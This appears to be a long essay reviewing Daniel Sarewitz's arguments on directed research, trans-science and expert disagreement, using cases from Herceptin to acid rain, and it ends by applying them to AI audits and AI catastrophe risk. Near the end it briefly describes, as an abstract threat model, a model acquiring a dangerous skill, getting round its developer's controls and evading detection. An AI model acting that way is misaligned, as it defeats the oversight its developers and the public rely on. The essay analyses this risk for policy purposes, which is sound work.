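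Bizzarri and three colleagues raised a different difficulty in the journal *Organisms*. They noted that sailors navigated successfully by the stars for two thousand years while believing a false cosmology. In *Saving science. A reply*, Sarewitz (2017) answered that the sailors didn't need a theory at all, and that steam engines and vaccines also came before the science that explained them. He is right about the history, but it narrows his claim that technology keeps science honest. A device's success is evidence for a theory only if the design depends on the theory being correct.

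### Patients choose the projects

Sarewitz's most detailed example is a breast cancer programme run by the Army. Fran Visco, a Philadelphia trial lawyer who had had breast cancer, was the first president of the National Breast Cancer Coalition, an alliance of patient groups. In 1992 the coalition asked researchers how much new money they could spend well, settled on $300 million and lobbied for it. Most of the money had to go through the Department of Defense because of an accident of budgeting, and Congress gave the Army $210 million.

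The initial plan was to pass most of this on to the National Cancer Institute, the government's main funder of cancer research. But its director told the advocates that researchers set priorities from the bottom up and that their momentum was hard to influence. The Army's research director, Major General Richard Travis, promised the advocates a say in decisions. Patient advocates helped plan the programme and make the final choice of projects, and eventually joined the panels that judged the proposals' merits.

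The programme's first round of grants funded Dennis Slamon's work on a therapy aimed at a specific biological target. Reviewers at the National Institutes of Health had rejected the project several times because the conventional wisdom was that targeted therapies wouldn't work. The research led directly to Herceptin, one of the most important breast cancer drugs of recent decades. Slamon admits he may have doubted whether lay people could review science meaningfully, but he gives the advocates full credit for the programme's openness to unpopular ideas.

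Slamon already had the idea, however, and the advocates changed who could approve it. Herceptin is therefore good evidence for letting outsiders help choose among scientists' proposals, but much weaker evidence for letting them set the questions. *Response to New Atlantis piece about "Saving Science (from itself)* (2016), a post on a laboratory's blog, also objected that Herceptin was the essay's only biomedical example of the military model. That is slightly unfair, because Sarewitz also credits the programme with funding palbociclib, a drug approved in 2015, but two drugs are still a small sample.

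After twenty years and some $2 billion, Visco herself was disappointed to see researchers rushing from one fashionable topic to the next and building careers "around one gene or one protein". Sarewitz says this happened because the Army could fund unusual research but had neither the money nor the authority to make everyone else in cancer research work towards the same goal, as the military had done with jets.

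In 2010 the coalition set its own deadline of 2020 for ending breast cancer. A *Nature* editorial objected, "Discovery does not answer to deadlines." The coalition went ahead with the Artemis Project, in which advocates set the agenda and about thirty scientists worked on a preventive vaccine. Later it added research on metastasis, the spread of a cancer to other parts of the body.

The deadline passed without an end to breast cancer. National Breast Cancer Coalition (2020) said its progress would remain inadequate until the disease was eliminated or no longer harmful, but that trials of the vaccine in people would begin late that year. Weller (2020), in *An Evaluation of Work over the Breast Cancer Deadline 2020 Period*, prepared for the coalition, credited the coalition with helping to bring about the vaccine. Two years later, National Breast Cancer Coalition's *Artemis Summary of Seed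 Grants 2022* (2022) still described preclinical work, the stage before human trials. The partner in that work was the National Cancer Institute, whose way of setting priorities had led the advocates to turn to the Army thirty years before. National Breast Cancer Coalition (2024) reported that in November 2024 the project's two main questions were still how to stop breast cancer before it starts and how to keep it from becoming lethal.

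In 2016, Sarewitz wrote that whether the vaccine would succeed was "the wrong question", and that people should ask why it took a lawyer to get scientists to attempt it. This is hard to reconcile with an essay that judges research by whether the resulting technology works. By that standard, the missed deadline counts against the project, though not heavily. Most attempts at new cancer treatments fail, and there was no comparison group of thirty scientists who received the same support but were left to direct their own work.

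### The web, Wi-Fi and rapamycin

The New Atlantis published letters responding to the essay, with Sarewitz's replies, as *Must Science Be Useful?*. Michael Merrifield, who headed the physics and astronomy school at the University of Nottingham, noted that he had read the essay on the World Wide Web, a by-product of particle physics at CERN, over a wireless connection that used technology from Australian radio astronomers who had wanted to clean up faint signals from space. He also cited magnetic resonance imaging, for which Peter Mansfield of his department shared a Nobel Prize. He repeated the physicist J. J. Thomson's argument that surgeons in the First World War used X-rays to find bullets, but a research programme on finding bullets would have produced better probes rather than X-rays.

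Sarewitz replied that scientists built the web to solve a practical problem, sharing information between laboratories. Radio astronomy grew out of work at Bell Labs on noise in overseas telephone calls. The structural biologist Stephen Curry had listed antibiotics among the successes of curiosity-driven research, but Alexander Fleming was studying resistance to infection when he discovered penicillin.

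These are fair corrections, but they don't settle much. If sharing data among particle physicists is a practical problem, then pure research regularly creates practical problems, and funding it is one way to get them solved. One could also trace Wi-Fi back past Bell Labs to the physicists who discovered radio waves without thinking of telephone calls, so either side can support its case by choosing where the story starts. Sarewitz did not respond to the examples of X-rays and magnetic resonance imaging.

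The writer Kenneth Silber offered rapamycin as a counterexample. It is probably the most troublesome case for Sarewitz, who did not respond to it either. In the 1960s a Canadian medical expedition collected soil on Easter Island to find out why the islanders didn't get tetanus. The samples eventually reached Ayerst Pharmaceuticals, where Suren Sehgal found a bacterium in them that made an antifungal compound, rapamycin. The compound also suppressed the immune system, so it seemed to have no medical use, and Ayerst planned to destroy it when the company closed the laboratory in 1983. Sehgal kept it in his freezer and resumed work on it four years later. Doctors now use rapamycin to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs because it suppresses the immune system.

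Ayerst found rapamycin through a managed search for antimicrobial drugs, not through free curiosity, and nearly discarded it, the programme's best find, because it didn't fit that goal. Sarewitz's essay approves of a similar decision. Jeff Marqusee, who managed environmental research for the Department of Defense, ended a project on signs of stress in protected animals because it would yield endless correlations without telling the manager of a military base why a species was declining. Marqusee acknowledged that the project might have had some useful spin-off. Nobody knows how many discoveries like rapamycin such decisions prevent, or how much money they save on projects that would have produced nothing useful.

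Jeff Tsao of Sandia National Laboratories and Venkatesh Narayanamurti of Harvard gave the most useful reply, because they tried to say when close ties between science and technology help. Quantum mechanics began as curiosity, then developed alongside the transistor and other devices, and is now developing alongside quantum computing. Geneticists chose the fruit fly because it was convenient for studying heredity, and a requirement that research be useful would have ruled it out. This account can explain both the jet engine, which engineers could improve because it already existed, and X-rays, which no customer could have asked for before they were discovered.

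They also argued that young fields always make mistakes, as physics did with the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Sarewitz thought the current problems looked more like those of an old field than a young one, since overpublication and bias affect mature fields too.

Curry accepted many of the essay's complaints about academic science but thought that Sarewitz underrated experiment, which can refute a theory even when there is no technology to sell. He also objected that Sarewitz wanted someone to manage science but hardly explained how, beyond a couple of military examples. Gerald Barnett, a writer on research policy, defended Bush, who had run the wartime projects and knew that directed research could produce good science. Bush's point was that people working on an institution's problem are not free to pursue a mystery they come across. Barnett thought that universities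 already had too much management, and Sarewitz partly agreed, since counting papers and grants is a form of management.

In his answers, Sarewitz partly retreated from the essay's position. Governments should support the pure pursuit of knowledge, he wrote, and insulate it from "calls for relevance". He liked Alvin Weinberg's suggestion of treating it as an overhead, a fraction of the country's other spending on research and technology. In his letter to *Organisms*, he rejected the choice between autonomous and controlled science, and said he had never met anyone who wanted the state to control science fully. He saw the task as designing institutions that bring creative scientists together with practical problems.

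Sarewitz took his example from his critics, Bizzarri and colleagues, who saw Youyou Tu's discovery of the malaria drug artemisinin as a success outside the mainstream. Tu found the drug by searching old Chinese medical texts, but she was working in a programme that the Chinese authorities had organised because North Vietnam needed to protect its soldiers from malaria. She had both a problem to solve and the freedom to look for the answer somewhere unusual. The editors of *Organisms* were not persuaded, and pointed out that Einstein had no application in mind when he developed general relativity.

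This milder position is much easier to defend than the "beautiful lie", and most of his critics could accept it. The remaining disagreement is over how much money should go to undirected research. Sarewitz said this was a question for policymakers, and neither he nor the letter writers proposed a figure.

### Auditing AI companies

In 2013 House Republicans tried to make researchers more accountable with a bill requiring the National Science Foundation to certify every grant as being in the "national interest". Scientists feared political interference. Sarewitz wanted stronger rules. He told Congress that nearly any grant would pass and that the plan amounted to "rubber stamping", according to Undark. The bill never left committee.

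His complaint about isolated academics hardly applies to AI companies. Their researchers work towards products, and customers quickly notice when a model can't do what the company advertised. But a product's success shows only that it does what its buyers wanted. The Air Force could learn from a jet engine's performance whether the engineering was sound, but not whether people under the flight path would put up with the noise. Accountability to users leaves out everyone who is affected by AI without choosing to use it. Brooke Struck, another of the letter writers, warned that companies and governments usually want what sells, which isn't necessarily what works.

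Outside audits, in which independent reviewers check how a company controls its risks, are one way to fill this gap. How much they achieve depends on who sets the standards. If companies hired auditors before anyone had defined a good result, each auditor would probably measure a company against the company's own rules.

The Army let breast cancer patients help decide which research to fund. An audit of this kind would give the public much less influence, because an auditor who checks internal controls examines how a company carries out plans it has already made. It also matters who hires the auditor. Marqusee told his staff to serve only the people who would use the results, not the researchers, but an auditor who hopes for another contract from the company has a reason to please it.

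Effective audits would need at least three things: standards set by someone other than the companies, findings that the public can read, and an outside body that can delay a release or stop a project when the findings are bad. People likely to be affected could help set the standards, as the patients did. Published findings could expose security weaknesses, however, and a body with the power to stop projects would sometimes stop one that would have led to a discovery like rapamycin. But if the body lacked that power, a company could pass its audit as easily as a grant would have passed the national-interest test.

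## What experts can settle in political disputes

People in most political disputes want different things, unlike the patients who helped to run the Army's breast cancer programme, who all wanted the same thing from research. Sarewitz thought American scientists were harming themselves by taking sides in these disputes. In his January 2013 column "Science must be seen to bridge the political divide", he proposed that they make a New Year's resolution to win the confidence of politicians and voters in both parties by showing that science is bipartisan.

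Sarewitz's main evidence was a letter in which 68 Nobel laureates endorsed Barack Obama for president. Of the 43 with a record of political donations, only five had ever given to a Republican. These figures appear in *Science is partisan*, a hostile Freethought Blogs post by the biologist PZ Myers that quotes the column at length.

Sarewitz feared that science could lose both its funding and its credibility. Research had received a steady 10 percent of non-defence discretionary spending for more than forty years, under both parties. In a passage that the conservative blog Power Line reproduced, he warned that one way to lose this support would be to convince House Republicans that science was a Democratic special interest. He thought credibility was at risk because advice on subjects such as fisheries or obesity mixes natural science with claims about how people and governments behave. Republicans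 generally doubt that government can steer society, so they have a reason to distrust such advice when it comes from open Democrats.

In *New Year's resolution for scientists*, the climate scientist Judith Curry (2013) approvingly quotes Daniel Sarewitz's remedy. He wanted panels that advise the government on divisive issues to include scientists with different politics, who could disclose their views voluntarily. He considered this a small step because many panels already balance universities, companies and non-governmental groups. Politicians would then find it harder to dismiss a panel's findings as junk science or to defend a policy with claims that the panel had contradicted.

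Myers thought the column blamed scientists for something Republicans had done. He argued that scientists vote Democratic because prominent Republicans treat evolution and climate change as open questions. He granted that Democrats were about as likely as Republicans to oppose vaccines and more likely to oppose genetically modified crops. But he saw no virtue in bipartisanship for its own sake, and thought scientists should tell a party when it is wrong.

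Myers has a point about cause and effect. If one party rejects evolution, biologists will tend to give money to the other, whatever they think about taxes, so we can't tell from the donations who started the quarrel. He was less fair in saying the column gave no serious advice, because he overlooked the proposal about panels.

However, agreement across party lines is impressive only when the people agreeing are competent and could have disagreed. In a field with few Republicans, organisers would have to pick some members partly for their politics, and adding a creationist to a panel on evolution would make its advice worse. The proposal works best where a field already has good scientists from both parties who haven't made their affiliation public.

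### An excess of objectivity

Myers assumed that the facts favored one side. Sarewitz had long argued that in many disputes there are enough facts to support every side, which he called an "excess of objectivity". He explains in *Science and Environmental Policy* that different disciplines study different parts of a complex problem with different methods. Each produces valid facts, but these don't combine into a single account, so each side can choose the ones that suit it.

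In the late 1990s, for example, researchers calculated that the United States produced 24 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, which suggests that the country had a duty to cut its emissions. Other researchers estimated that its young forests might absorb more carbon than its industry and transport emitted, which suggests that it had no such duty.

More research often raises new questions, which is how science makes progress, but politicians need enough agreement to act within weeks or a few years. Sarewitz also thought politicians preferred to argue about science because it was safer, since experts could speak for them and nobody had to admit whose interests were at stake.

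His best case is the dispute over acid rain, which pitted protection of the Northeast's lakes and forests against the interests of the Midwest's coal-burning power plants. Congress paid for a ten-year, $600 million research programme that produced excellent science but no agreed view of the problem. The political solution came in 1990 from an economic device, tradable permits to emit sulphur oxides, which eased Midwestern lawmakers' fears about cost. Sarewitz argues that scientists had a clear job only after that, to monitor whether the policy worked.

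This somewhat understates the role of science. Sulphur permits make sense only if sulphur causes the damage, and it was scientists who had raised the alarm about acid rain. The research was conclusive enough to show what to limit, but it couldn't determine how much the Midwest should pay to protect the Northeast's lakes.

Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, compared such disputes with the 2000 presidential election. The result depended on Florida, where the certified margin was 537 votes out of almost six million, and machines had rejected more than 175,000 ballots because they showed too many choices or none. Sarewitz imagined the parties handing the count to disinterested experts. Statisticians would have modelled the voting machines and psychologists would have studied the confusing ballots, but somebody would still have had to decide what counted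 as a valid vote. An unofficial recount sponsored by the *Miami Herald* found that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most people accepted the new president.

The example is clever, but it makes the theory look stronger than it is. A court can decide who becomes president because legal rules determine who wins. Politics can settle what to do about acid in a lake, but neither a court nor a vote can decide how much acid the lake and its fish can tolerate.

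### The reactor accident nobody can measure

Some questions are beyond science for a more basic reason, which is that the measurements they require are impractical. When Alvin Weinberg introduced the term trans-science in 1972, one of his main examples was the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor. The New Atlantis quotes him as saying that engineers would have to build perhaps 1,000 reactors and run them for 10,000 years to measure it directly.

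They can estimate it instead. Weinberg's later essay *Science and Its Limits* describes how analysts list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, such as a pump that doesn't start followed by a valve that doesn't close, and combine the known failure rates of the parts. But they can never be sure the list is complete. A 1975 study led by Norman Rasmussen put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Rasmussen thought this might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. For 500 reactors, that range is from one melt every four years to one every 400.

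Operating experience narrows the range of plausible estimates of the risk of a reactor melt. If the chance of a melt in one reactor-year is p, the chance of no melt in n reactor-years is roughly e^(−pn). After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the world's light-water reactors ran for about 1,500 reactor-years without another melt. If the true risk had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of that record would have been only 22 percent, so *Science and Its Limits* concludes with 78 percent confidence that the risk was lower.

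Weinberg wrote that time "annihilates uncertainty" about the frequency of accidents. That was too hopeful, because the formula holds only if reactors fail independently, and in 2011 a single tsunami led to three core melts at Fukushima. He was more cautious about the consequences of accidents. Most of the cancers predicted after a large accident would come from very small doses of radiation, and even a mouse experiment could need many millions of animals to prove a genetic effect at such doses.

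*Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to the journal *Minerva*, complained that Weinberg's examples mixed questions that science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet. Sarewitz's examples would benefit from the same distinction. His trans-scientific questions include whether open markets benefit every trading partner, why obesity is rising and whether genetically modified crops yield more than conventional ones. On crops, he says that controlled field trials and surveys of working farms often disagree, and that the data can't show which is the better guide to the future. But a trial measures what a seed can yield in known conditions, while a survey measures what farmers get. A farmer would want to know both, and researchers could study the gap between them.

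### Does this excuse ignoring good science?

The most serious objection to the theory is that if every side has its own valid facts, a politician can dismiss any unwelcome finding as the other side's. Climate change is the obvious test case because Sarewitz wrote about it for so long.

His early essay makes a weak case that the expert consensus on global warming is "illusory". Its main evidence is a 1997 e-mail exchange. Six prominent scientists had circulated a statement that "climatic disruption" was under way and that the United States should cut its emissions. Tom Wigley, a leading climate modeller, objected that none of the six was an authority on climate data and that the word "disruption" had no scientific basis. John Holdren, one of the six, replied that the subject also belonged to ecologists, oceanographers and energy analysts.

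Sarewitz asks what a policymaker should do when such experts disagree. But the statement endorsed the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that reviews climate research for governments, and Wigley cited the same reports against it. The dispute was about how alarming a word to use and how soon to act. That supports Sarewitz's point about values, but it counts against calling the consensus illusory.

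His forest example has a similar flaw. The figure for the American share of emissions comes from fairly routine accounting, while the claim that forests absorbed more than the country emitted rested on a single new paper. Both were published science, but a policymaker had much better reason to rely on the emissions figure.

By 2010 Sarewitz was more careful. His column "Curing climate backlash" followed the exposure of climate scientists' e-mails at the University of East Anglia and the discovery of errors in an IPCC report, including an unsupported claim about melting Himalayan glaciers. He allowed that the e-mails and errors might have little bearing on the weight of evidence for human-caused warming. But he suspected systematic bias, because he could hardly imagine the report including an equally bad claim that the glaciers were *not* retreating.

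Mostly, though, Sarewitz blamed the policies tied to climate science. For nearly twenty years, campaigners and many researchers had said the science required international treaties, emissions targets and carbon markets. American conservatives disliked all of these, so they came to distrust the science. Sarewitz recommended policies with earlier benefits, such as protecting cities against climate damage and developing better energy technology, and concluded that the existing science was "plenty good enough to support action."

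Sarewitz's position removes a favourite excuse for delay. If more research won't end a dispute, governments have no reason to wait until it does.

The 2016 essay still overstates the disagreement among experts. It says that the consensus rests on physics that scientists have understood for over a century, but that on the rate and severity of future impacts "no semblance of consensus among experts remains." Yet even in the 1990s the IPCC expected a further rise of between 1.8 and 6.3 degrees Fahrenheit over the following century. The top of that range calls for much more drastic action than the bottom, but even the bottom means further warming. A politician who says only that the experts can't agree leaves out their most useful point of agreement, which is that the climate will keep warming.

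### Publishing the disagreements

In October 2011 Sarewitz suggested a way to show disagreement without using it as an excuse. He had just served on a task force on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. His column "The voice of science: let's agree to disagree", excerpted in Pielke's *Sarewitz on Consensus* (2011), reported that the group had argued for months about almost everything. The final report left out many ideas because too few members backed them, though nobody had shown the ideas were wrong.

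Sarewitz preferred the practice of the US Supreme Court. Its justices vote openly and sign their opinions, and the dissenters argue as forcefully as the majority. Expert reports written this way would give politicians well-reasoned alternatives and keep ideas available in case circumstances changed.

A body such as the IPCC would give up something valuable by publishing dissents. *Scientific consensus-seeking*, a chapter on the panel's methods, notes that people see the panel's authority as resting on its ability to communicate a consensus. A well-written dissent by one scientist can also look as weighty as the opinion of the other twenty. The court's practice of publishing the vote helps with this second problem, because everyone can tell an eight-to-one decision from a five-to-four.

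The 2011 column seems to conflict with the one from 2013, in which Sarewitz hoped politically mixed panels would endorse the same findings. The two are consistent if the panels publish signed dissents. An opinion signed by both Republicans and Democrats is much more informative when members are free to dissent.

### Asking the public early

Sarewitz thought experts had even less authority to settle disputes about new technologies. In his 2010 column "Not by experts alone", he argued that technologies such as the car and the coal-fired power station become extremely hard to change once a society depends on them. The best time to influence a technology is therefore early, when nobody knows how it will turn out and, as he put it, "no one (or everyone) is an expert."

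Sarewitz cited American nuclear power as a warning. Government and industry rushed it into use in the 1960s with little public debate, made poor technical choices and then met a backlash that left regulation too rigid to deal with the waste. He contrasted this with stem-cell research, where a bitter moral argument about embryos had encouraged scientists to develop a wider range of methods before the therapy had cured anyone. He wanted a small share of the federal research budget to be routinely set aside to pay for such discussions.

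Sarewitz and the political scientist David Guston had already designed a programme for this in *Real-time technology assessment* (2002). They complained that assessors usually studied a technology from outside the laboratory and advised society on how to cope with the results. They wanted social scientists to work alongside the researchers from the start, so that their findings could change the technology.

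The work has four parts. In analogical case studies, the assessors examine how society handled comparable technologies. They map the research programme to show who is working on what. For communication and early warning, they use surveys and analysis of published material to track changes in knowledge and attitudes, and to catch problems as they emerge. For assessment and choice, they use scenarios and discussions to compare the ways a technology might develop, and report the results to the people developing it.

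In 2001 the US government was spending more than $400 million a year on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, and promising sweeping benefits. The technology entrepreneur Bill Joy was warning that self-replicating machines could bring disaster. Guston and Sarewitz declined to choose between these predictions. They recommended small decisions, close monitoring and a readiness to change course, none of which requires a correct forecast. Cities can't predict hurricanes far ahead either, but they can adopt building codes and emergency plans.

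Arizona State University later set up a centre, CNS-ASU, to try the method on nanotechnology. The centre's own account lists databases of papers and patents, polls of the public and of leading scientists, and work in which social scientists prompted laboratory researchers to reconsider their decisions. In March 2008 it also held a national citizens' forum on using nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities.

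In *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008) describe how 74 people at six sites, each paid $500, read a 61-page briefing and met for a weekend. The participants then questioned experts in nine two-hour online sessions and met for a second weekend to write recommendations. All six groups doubted that existing regulation was effective, and five wanted research on treating disease to come before research on enhancement.

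The participants also became less confident that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks. Beforehand, 82 percent were at least somewhat certain of this, and afterwards 66 percent were, a net change of about a dozen people. Over the same month, the share who thought most *scientists* were confident about the benefits rose from 92 to 96 percent, so the participants hadn't simply adopted what they took to be the expert view. Support for a government guarantee of access to expensive enhancements rose from 57 to 63 percent.

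The volunteers were somewhat more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole, and no policymaker had promised to act on what they wrote. The forum is decent evidence that ordinary people can learn a difficult subject and form their own judgement of it. The 2002 design was meant to let such judgements change the technology, and the forum provides no evidence that they do.

### Capability tests and the chance of catastrophe

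Some questions about AI risk are ordinary scientific questions. A laboratory can run a model many times on a fixed set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, and another laboratory can repeat the test. People may object that the tasks don't resemble real attacks, or that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, but more testing can address both objections.

The chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in the next few decades is trans-scientific, and harder to estimate than the chance of Weinberg's reactor accident. If the true risk were 1 percent a year, the world would have about a 90 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years by the reactor formula, so a decade without one would hardly distinguish that risk from no risk. Experience also builds up more slowly with AI. Hundreds of similar reactors run for decades, while AI developers keep replacing their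 models with more capable ones, and an old model's good record is weak evidence about a new one.

Analysts could borrow Rasmussen's method and break a catastrophe into steps. A model might have to acquire a dangerous skill, get round its developer's controls and avoid detection for long enough to do harm. Tests can measure parts of each step, which would turn much of the argument into a scientific one. But tests can't show that the analysts have thought of every route, or that a model will behave in the world as it did in the test. So two researchers can accept the same test results and still give very different odds of disaster. A panel that published one averaged figure would hide why its members disagreed. Signed opinions, each stating what evidence would change its authors' minds, would be far more useful to a government.

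It is still unsafe to ignore the experts who are worried. Sarewitz credits scientists with bringing ozone depletion, acid rain and climate change to public attention. A government that insists on measuring how often a catastrophe happens before it acts has to wait for catastrophes. Even if the numbers in a warning are little better than guesses, it may be possible to check the mechanism it describes. Precautions that sacrifice little can be worth taking even if only the most worried experts turn out to be right. A more demanding precaution, such as halting development, gives up real benefits to reduce a risk that nobody can measure, and expertise cannot determine how much benefit is worth giving up for a given reduction in risk.

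Researchers have already applied one part of real-time technology assessment, the analogical case study, to large language models. A talk in the conference session *Not Doomed to Repeat It* (2024) reports that the work helped to shape research and policy agendas when there was very little evidence about the models' social effects, though the lack of numbers puzzled some readers. (This is the speaker's own assessment.)

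The rest of the method, making small decisions and monitoring them closely, suits effects of AI that a society can notice and reverse, such as a bad tutoring program in schools. It suits irreversible disasters much less well, because the mistake couldn't be corrected. Guston and Sarewitz say only that small steps favor manageable consequences, without ensuring them. People who expect an irreversible disaster will want limits in place before monitoring finds a problem, and will have to persuade those who don't expect one. A citizens' forum like the one in 2008 could be used to find out how long people would wait for a new medicine, for example, in exchange for more safety testing of the AI that might discover it, but not to settle how likely a disaster is.
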